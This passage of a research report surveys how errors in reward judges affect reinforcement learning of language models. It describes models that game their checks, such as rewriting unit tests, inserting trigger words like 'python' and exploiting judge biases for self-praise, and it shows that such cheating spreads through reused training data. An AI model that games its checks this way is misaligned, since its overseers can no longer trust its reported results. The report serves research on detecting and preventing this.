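OpenAI then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality unintentionally gave higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

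OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without those instructions as in replies with them. OpenAI concludes that the model carried the habit over from one setting to the other.

Reusing the model's output could then strengthen the habit. Reinforcement learning made creature words more common, and some of the resulting replies became examples for later models to imitate. Those models started out more likely to use the words. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

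OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's replies dropped. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

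This case concerned style rather than safety and was mostly harmless. It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused replies and how much from the reward itself, which may still have been in use when the model's training began. But a harmful habit could spread the same way, and might be harder to find than an unusual word.

### Cheating inherited through training data

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that reused output can pass on a fault. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same kind of number puzzle, set up as a programming task with one file for the solution and another for the test that checks it. A model could solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test so that it always passed. Training rewarded any reply that passed the test, while the researchers separately checked whether the model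 had solved the puzzle.

Researchers collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed a test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without being told to. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the same test they had cheated to pass.

Without these examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the other six to imitate the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models began cheating within 100 steps and eventually cheated in 80% to 90% of their replies, while their true performance collapsed. The remaining four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all, so the risk from a few bad examples depends heavily on the model.

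The students also inherited a particular method of cheating. When Qwen2.5-7B, which was given examples, cheated, it almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which started cheating without examples, always changed the target number. After reinforcement learning, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that involved cheating also rose from 3% to 38% on a different programming benchmark.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed all the cheats before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated in later training and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any remedy they tried. Removing the cheats required a true check on every example, but only once.

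Yuan and colleagues describe a similar sequence in GPT-5's refusal training, where a judge filters example answers before reinforcement learning begins. If this judge and the one that supplies the rewards both miss the same kind of harmful reply, the first stage could train the model to write such replies and the second could reward it for them.

### When amplification stays bounded

Reusing a model's output doesn't always lead to runaway growth. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that repeatedly retrain on a growing mixture of human and machine labels. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Suppose that training on any dataset shifts some measure of bias, such as the share of images labelled "nurse", by at most δ from its level in the data. Then, however many rounds follow:

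total amplification ≤ ((m + k)/m) × δ

To derive the formula, suppose the model's bias eventually settles at b above the human level. A share k/(m + k) of the data then carries that extra bias, and retraining adds up to δ, so at worst b = (k/(m + k))b + δ. Solving for b gives the bound. If δ is 2 percentage points, the bias can grow by at most 4 points when people supply half of the new labels, by at most 10 when they supply a fifth, and without limit when they supply none.

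The size of δ depends largely on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs that could show either nurses or doctors, where two thirds of the human labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the more likely label labels them all "nurse", and the next model learns from those labels. If the model instead draws labels at random in the same proportions as its training data, the share of "nurse" labels stays at two thirds.

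Their experiments mostly followed this pattern:

- In an image-classification task where half the pictures were of dogs, the model labelled 80% of the new data, but its share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 points. It became more accurate overall, because the dataset kept growing.
- In a second task, models labelled the people in photographs of activities that the data associated with women. The data had about 70% women, but the first model predicted 90%. After 16 rounds the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and 95% when it supplied half.
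- A small language model completed sentences and then trained on its completions. When it sampled its words at random, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely completion, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the estimated bound.

In the second task, the starting error was so large that it grew almost as fast even when humans labeled half of the new data. The third task shows that the bound can fail in practice, because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone and later models may add more error.

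An error rate can also stay stable without being corrected. In the earlier example of a judge that misses 75% of one kind of harmful text, a guard that samples its labels in proportion would keep missing about 75%.

The theorem also assumes that the texts or images come from the same source in every round and that only the labels change. This is reasonable for a guard classifier that developers retrain on similar traffic each time. It doesn't hold for a policy, which writes new replies after every update and can produce more and more replies that its judge gets wrong.

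## The case that harm depends on whether training can exploit the mistake

A judge's false accept rate depends on the replies it grades, so training can change the rate by changing the policy's replies. Suppose a judge never fails a good reply, the only harmful replies it passes are those that open with a disclaimer, and 1% of the policy's harmful replies open that way. Then α is 0.01 and J is 0.99, and the theory of random errors predicts nearly perfect learning. But each harmful reply with a disclaimer earns the full reward, so training can make disclaimers more common. If every harmful reply ends up with one, α rises to 1 and J falls to 0.

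Gupta and Joshi call a patterned false accept exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger (here, the disclaimer) often enough for training to reinforce it. They argue that the harm a mistake does depends more on whether it is exploitable than on its initial rate.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program that had the correct answers gave the rewards. The researchers altered it to make one type of mistake at a time, and recorded the policy's true accuracy separately. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four replies per problem.

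They describe four outcomes. In an ideal run, the judge makes almost no mistakes. In a delayed run, the trained model's accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the trained models solved on the first attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo solved 16.2%.

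| Planted mistake | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Fails right answers in a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
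| Passes any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Qwen lost 3.4 points when trained with a judge that passed half of all wrong answers at random. The "python" judge accepted few wrong answers at first, yet training with it destroyed both models' ability to do the task. OLMo, at 80.0%, hadn't caught up when training ended, so calling its result a "delay" is generous. Otherwise, Egashira and colleagues found much the same pattern with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

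### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Policies rewarded for "Certainly" started their replies with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Those rewarded for "python" began writing Python-like code, followed by an invented result. In one example, the code's supposed output for the sum above was about −33.05, but the correct answer is 79.637.

Once nearly every reply contains the trigger, nearly every reply passes and earns the same reward, so learning stops. The policy keeps whatever skill it had by then, which is why "Certainly" led to a plateau. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar stall in a task that required both a decision and the reasons for it. When the judge checked only the decision, 137 of 150 training steps gave no learning signal, and the true score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714. With an exact judge, it rose to 0.871.

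Egashira and colleagues express the difference between the two words as a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate each reply's advantage A* from the correct verdicts instead of the judge's, then average it over S_t, the set of replies that contain trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × (sum of A* over the replies in S_t)

A positive C(t) means that replies with the trigger are better than average. In the earlier group of eight replies, the correct advantage was +1.73 for each of the two acceptable replies and −0.58 for each of the six bad ones. If the trigger appears in both acceptable replies and in two bad ones, C(t) is +0.58. If it appears only in bad replies, C(t) is −0.58.

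To test the measure, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's replies. They trained a separate model for each phrase, with a judge that passed any reply containing it. Four of the results show the range:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of replies before training | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
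| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the common ones caused collapse. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without ever answering. The less common ones tended to disappear, because correct replies also earned rewards and seldom contained them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were less common at first, because the policy used them more as it got better at sums. Accuracy then stalled.

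Gupta and Joshi summarize this by saying that harm follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues give no such formula, and the results for these four phrases don't fit one. The product for "reason step by" is only twice the product for "let me verify" (−0.017 and −0.008), but one model ended at 2% and the other at 89%. A gap that large looks more like a tipping point than a steady relationship.

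Results with triggers that work only some of the time also suggest a tipping point. When the judge passed 80% of wrong replies containing "python", neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't adopt the trick at all. A likely reason is that replies using the trigger are almost always wrong, so they pass only as often as the trigger works. Once a policy can solve more than half the problems, a trigger that works half the time gets less reward on average than an ordinary reply. Conditional advantage can't capture this, because its formula doesn't include how often the trigger works.

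### When exploits outgrow correct replies

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for exploits to gain ground, assuming a fixed judge that never fails a correct reply. Let h be the share of exploits among the replies that pass. Divide all replies into correct ones (G), exploits (H) and rejected ones (N), and let s be the direction in which the policy's parameters must move to make a group more likely. Then h grows exactly when:

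(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the change that favours correct replies over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct replies. It can also be negative, in which case it holds exploits back. The second term is never negative and increases with h, so exploits that are already common reinforce themselves.

If the policy had one adjustable number for each group, the first term would be −1 and the second 2h. The exploits' share of passing replies would then grow only if it were already more than half. A real network uses the same parameters for many prompts, so an exploit can become dominant from a much smaller starting share. One likely reason is that a single trick may work on every prompt, whereas a correct answer to one problem doesn't answer the next.

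### A narrower error that did more harm

The judge that tolerated near misses shows that the direction of an error can matter more than its size. For the sum above, a 10% tolerance passes any answer from about 71.7 to 87.6. Widening the tolerance to 100% lowered the models' final accuracy by only another two to four points.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the range, so that the judge passed near misses on only one side of the right answer. This judge made fewer false accepts at the start, but the policies trained on its verdicts ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A policy that can only estimate is most likely to pass if it aims for the middle of the range. The middle is the right answer when the judge accepts the full range, but about 83.6 when it accepts only the upper half, so the half-range judge rewards consistent overestimates. In the same way, a safety judge that passed slightly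 overcautious replies, but never slightly permissive ones, might push a policy towards needless refusals.

### Patterned false rejects

If a judge's only mistakes are false rejects, every reply that earns a reward is correct. The policy can earn more only by writing correct replies in a form the judge accepts, so training usually teaches it to avoid the fault. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the judge rejected every reply in English, so almost every correct answer failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

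The policy can't learn when it finds no form of reply that passes, such as when a judge fails every reply to a whole class of prompts. Milder false rejects can also do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model scored 51.82 when trained with a rule-based checker and 54.46 when the researchers repaired the checker's false rejects.

In refusal training, false rejects may be more dangerous than they are in arithmetic, because the policy can always refuse. Suppose a judge rejects helpful answers about medication overdoses and accepts refusals of the same questions. If the rulebook calls for an answer, both verdicts are wrong, so J is negative for those prompts and training teaches the policy to refuse.

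### Wrong answers that offer no general trick

Zhu and Kang took wrong answer keys from a model's own mistakes. These errors are patterned, but no single trick lets a model match them all. The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. First attempts did not show all of the damage. When given several attempts at each problem, the model trained entirely on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than it had before training.

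Gupta and Joshi classify these as errors that the policy could not exploit, but Zhu and Kang describe the policy as exploiting its own flawed habits, since it earned 149% more reward on average with the wrong keys than with correct ones. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the policy could earn reward by repeating a particular mistake on one question, but that mistake did not help on other questions, so the harm stayed limited.

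One of Zhu and Kang's results is harder to reconcile with this view. When they used random numbers as answer keys, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the starting model's. A policy can't learn to predict random numbers, so training couldn't exploit the error, but it still did more damage than the model's own mistakes. GRPO's normalization may be part of the cause. If only one reply in a group of 16 matches the key by chance, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, however poor its reasoning.

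### How far the pattern holds

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that most apparent contradictions between studies arise because the studies examined different types of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false accepts lead to plateaus or collapse, and patterned errors that the policy can't trigger do gradual or limited harm. This explains why Plesner and colleagues found an imperfect judge good enough while Zhu and Kang found noisy data destructive.

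The survey includes faults that nobody planted. In one study, a language-model judge accepted replies that contained only a reasoning opener, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, gaps in software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The policy never learned to seek out those gaps, and the amount of wrongly rewarded code didn't grow over 800 steps.

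This evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. The reliance on Qwen matters because Khalifa and colleagues found that some Qwen models took up a form of cheating that a Llama model resisted. Several central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

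Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a test outside mathematics in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and to answer health questions, using a language model as the judge. They planted one bias at a time by adding a bonus to the judge's score for a behaviour such as using certain words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B exploited the bias in six of eight cases, starting between training steps 68 and 478. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare in the other two cases for the model to find it.

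The policy began exploiting the judge's preference sooner when the favoured feature was more strongly associated with good replies early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good replies than in others. In the instruction-following task, the policy exploited the preference for certain words (odds ratio 1.09) at step 116, a preferred format (0.86) at step 301 and self-praise (0.53) at step 478. The health task showed the same ordering. This pattern, which rests on only six runs, resembles the way phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread in the arithmetic task. Although self-praise was exploited last, it still left the model with 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

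### Older theory on corrupted rewards

Researchers had reached similar conclusions before language models were trained this way. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that a few wrong rewards can ruin learning. In one of their examples, an agent moves freely among 100 situations, at most two of which give a wrong reward. The agent settles in a situation with a falsely high reward, and in the long run loses 0.99 of a possible 1 point per step. Nobody could predict a loss this large from the average error rate of 2% alone.

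Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a gentler version of the problem. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then trained policies against the smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The true score followed:

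true score = d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score rises until d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls, even as the smaller model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed noise would make the true score rise more slowly than the smaller model's score but never fall, so the decline points to errors of some other kind.

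A better reward model delays the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

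The same rise and fall occurs when judges grade against written criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions with a weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

### Can a developer know in advance?

One objection is that researchers may call a mistake "exploitable" only after training has gone wrong. Conditional advantage partly answers this. If a developer already knows a phrase or habit that fools the judge, correct verdicts on a sample of the starting policy's replies can indicate whether rewarding it is likely to cause a plateau or a collapse. The measure can't reveal triggers that nobody has thought of. All 51 phrases appeared in at least 5% of replies, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with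 rarer ones.

The prediction also applies only to one pairing of policy and judge. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiments with an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote "python" during training, so the judge that had ruined the other models did not harm it. But the judge that tolerated near misses made Qwen collapse at nearly every tolerance they tried, whereas the other models had only plateaued. A judge's faults can also interact. When a judge both passed replies containing "Certainly" and failed all replies in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and its training was only delayed, while OLMo's training collapsed.

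Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made predictions before training. Their seven judges were language models that checked maths answers and sometimes passed empty ones, such as a lone "{". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the starting policy wrote it and how often the judge passed it. Multiplying the two gives what they call exposure. With 256 replies per step:

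expected rewards per step = 256 × share of replies with the pattern × judge's false accept rate

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false accept rate in only six of the 12. The policy never exploited a pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step, which a pattern would reach by appearing in 0.75% of replies if the judge always passed it. The policy also exploited patterns only on hard problems, where few other replies pass, so a reply that passes gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

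Accuracy predicted safety poorly in these runs. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate judge (93.3%) in only one.

Exposure also has limits. The untouched policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 replies, and exploitation occurred only after the researchers planted them through fine-tuning. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of four runs with one kind of planted pair, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, even though the second pattern's exposure before training was below the 1.92 threshold. A developer can measure exposure only for patterns already on the list.

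Watching the training run isn't enough to detect exploits. Moya and colleagues proved that, without outside evidence of correctness, the run's record looks the same whether the accepted replies are all correct or include exploits.

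## Are safety judges' mistakes random or patterned?

The hopeful results for guard classifiers and policies depend on errors that are random, or at least scattered among similar texts that the judge gets right. One way to check is to ask a judge about the same text several times, since a mistake made by chance won't always recur. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this with five judges, using the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. (The "policy" in their title is what this report calls the rulebook.) Two runs on identical input gave different verdicts between 0.7% and 6.8% of the time. A judge can't depart from its usual verdict on a text more often than two runs disagree, so chance explains at most about 7% of any of these judges' verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found almost no variation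 between runs for eight of 11 judges.

Many safety judges are wrong far more often than that, so most of their mistakes probably recur when they judge the same text again. Recurring mistakes can still average out in training, so it matters more whether error rates differ between kinds of text.

### What an accuracy figure hides

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 replies. One judge is the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful replies, and the other three are small general-purpose models. The published scores imply that 270 of the replies were harmful, so we can calculate the rates of false positives and false negatives.

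| Judge | Accuracy | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 90.1% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 77.2% | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.1% | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A judge that passed every reply would be right 54.7% of the time, so Qwen2.5-3B's 57.1% accuracy is only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier's mistakes are mostly false rejects, while the other three judges' are mostly false accepts, a difference the accuracy column doesn't show.

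The direction of error varies among larger judges too. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies. One of them, Fanar, made five to twenty misses for every false alarm, depending on the prompt. A fourth judge made more false alarms than misses.

### The same judge on harder replies

The HarmBench classifier did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four models, both directly and with several kinds of jailbreak. They used an existing judge, StrongREJECT, to select replies that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid others to label the rest.

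Four other judges were tested on 2,746 of the replies, split equally between harmful and harmless for each combination of model and attack, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B (J of about −0.10) and 58% accurate for Gemma-27B (J of about 0.16). If these rates held throughout training and the errors were otherwise random, training on this judge's verdicts would make Llama's policy worse and Gemma's better.

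Changing the cutoff wouldn't have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scores each reply. Depending on the attack, it had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one, when guessing would give 50%.

Accuracy also varied by topic and by request. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, average accuracy rose from 57% to 70%. Some of that rise is inevitable, because they chose the requests by accuracy. The judges also tended to misjudge the same replies, which wouldn't happen if their mistakes were random.

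These figures don't describe how judges perform on ordinary traffic, because StrongREJECT's filter removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, along with any harmful replies it missed. The audit therefore provides more evidence about false rejects than false accepts. According to the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of the 6,642 replies harmless, so 78% of StrongREJECT's alarms were false. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The filter may also have selected different kinds of replies from different models, which could explain some of the variation between them.

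### Style, surface features and language

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and these labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. The correct verdicts had hardly changed, so if the judges' errors were random, they should have stayed about as common as before.

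Bulleted lists made little difference, but stories changed the error rates of some judges considerably:

| Judge | α, original | α, story | β, original | β, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories, compared with six of the harmful originals. It also wrongly rejected fewer harmless texts, so its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%. Llama Guard 3 shifted slightly in the opposite direction, by one harmful reply and three harmless ones out of 50 each.

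A guard can easily learn to recognise a story. ShieldGemma missed 70% of harmful stories, so even an ideal guard trained on ShieldGemma's labels, with a cutoff of 0.5, would learn to pass them. The HarmBench classifier missed 36%, so a guard trained on its labels with the same cutoff could still learn to catch them.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied judges that compare two replies and say which is safer. They tested five features unrelated to safety, including apologetic wording, length and the order of the two replies. In one test, a judge compared a reply with a copy that differed only in the feature being tested, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time. Command R tended to prefer the plain copy, and Command R Plus called almost every pair a tie.

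The effects were much smaller in a more realistic test, which compared replies from two different models. Apologetic wording changed a model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and extra length changed it by about two at most. The order of the replies had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

It's unclear which test is closer to reinforcement learning. A policy's replies to one prompt can be very similar, which would give surface features more influence than they have when a judge compares replies from two different models. But in the GRPO set-ups described earlier, the judge usually scores each reply separately, and neither test examined that kind of scoring. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges which agreed more with human labellers weren't necessarily better at ignoring these features, so a developer can't rule out such biases by choosing the judge with the highest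 agreement.

Judges are also less consistent between languages on some topics than on others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess the same replies in English and in five machine translations. They measured each judge's consistency between languages on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. When asked whether a reply was safe, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.80 on violence, crime and similar topics but only 0.46 on replies about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Gemma 3 scored 0.75 and 0.29 on the same two groups of topics.

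Raw agreement doesn't show this inconsistency. Another judge, Command A, gave matching verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time on the second group of topics, but its consistency score was 0.09. It gave nearly every reply the same verdict, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. The study measures consistency, not accuracy, and some of the differences between languages may come from the translations.

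### Wrong verdicts or different rules?

Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what the rules should be. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies in the advice group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges were far more lenient. Neither verdict can be called a mistake until a rulebook settles whether the advice is allowed.

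Human labellers can't always tell whether a reply is harmful either. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 replies, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. After they resolved their own disagreements, only 132 replies were clearly harmful or clearly safe. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those and Llama Guard on 102, so even without the ambiguous replies, each judge was wrong more than a fifth of the time on this hard set.

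Weng and colleagues tried to separate the two problems by changing the rulebook but not the cases. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had acted safely. In one test, the researchers reworded the rulebook, and three annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same. In another, they replaced strict rules with lenient ones, which should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe.

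| Judge | Verdicts that differ when nothing changes | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' study, every judge responded several times more strongly to the lenient rules than to rewording, and all but one of the 516 changes resulting from the lenient rules went in the expected direction. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real changes and mere rewording with "comparable strength". Rewording still affected most judges. Moving the exceptions to the front of the rulebook changed 6% to 9% of verdicts for three of them, beyond the normal variation between runs.

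Some of those changes may be reasonable if the case is borderline. So the researchers counted only changes that followed an equivalent rewording and involved a clear case, which they defined as one that humans labeled the same way under strict and lenient rules. These made up 18% to 43% of the changes they examined, and 31% for GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge. They call this an upper bound because moving an exception might change its emphasis. A developer normally uses one wording throughout a training run, so any mistakes that wording causes will recur instead of cancelling out.

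In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found a bigger problem when the rulebook contradicts what a judge learned in its own training. They tested 13 judges on prompts that people had labelled according to each rulebook. One altered rulebook classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for neutral information.

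On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, these changes to the rulebook should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges altered only about 5%. Removing the rulebook changed their average accuracy by at most two percentage points. Both results suggest that the judges were mostly applying rules they had already learned.

Misunderstanding the new rules doesn't fully explain the judges' mistakes. When the researchers asked the judges to sort the same prompts into classes "1" and "2", with identical definitions but no mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most could also follow an absurd rulebook under which only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya still got 15% to 45% of verdicts wrong on prompts that would normally count as harmful but that this rulebook allowed.

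Two differences between the studies may explain why this result differs from the large response to lenient rules that Weng and colleagues measured. Their lenient rulebook covered the same risks and only raised the threshold for a violation, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed the treatment of whole topics. Weng's team also included far more borderline cases than the original dataset contained, and verdicts on such cases are easier to change.

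A judge that keeps to its old rules may give verdicts that are sensible by another company's standards but wrong by the developer's rulebook. These errors follow a pattern, because they occur on exactly the texts that the two sets of rules treat differently. At least two thirds of the verdicts that should have changed did not. If that holds for a whole topic, most of its labels will be wrong, and a guard trained on them will learn the judge's old rules instead of the developer's. Editing a judge's rulebook may therefore change a safeguard less than the developer expects.

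### When the judged model changes

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) shows that a safety judge's error rates can change substantially depending on the replies it reads. A judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed replies that an AI agent gave to the same prompts with and without access to its memories of earlier tasks. Going by human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies (4.5%) when the agent had no memory access and 112 of 678 (16.5%) when it did. The judge missed few unsafe replies in either case.

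The largest measured shift in a judge's error rate comes from question answering. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false accept rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83, so its J on Qwen3-32B's solutions was at most 0.17, even if it never rejected a right answer.

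Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious slips. Stronger ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three newer judges, including GPT-5, were also better at spotting a weaker model's errors. The problem may be worse when a model judges its own work, since *Verification Mirage* (2026) shows that models accept their own wrong answers to medical image questions more readily than those of other models.

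Safety judges may not follow the same trend. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the smaller models' replies were slightly harder to judge than the larger models'. All of these comparisons are also between different models or systems, not stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi suspect tests on a fixed set of replies understate how often a policy produces false accepts during training, but they note nobody has measured this directly.

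The closest evidence is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each reply against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The rise on medical questions was much the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

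These percentages are the share of new credits that were wrong, not false accept rates, so they could rise even if α stayed the same. Suppose a judge gives 100 new credits at one check, and 39 are wrong. If the policy then starts running out of real improvements to make, the judge might give 39 wrong credits but only 21 correct ones at a later check, which makes the wrong share 65%. The number of wrong credits also grew here, so a drop in correct credits can't fully explain the rise. The types of mistake, such as crediting a reply that met only part of a criterion, stayed in roughly the same proportions throughout. Training seems to have made the policy trigger the judge's existing weaknesses more often, without creating new ones.

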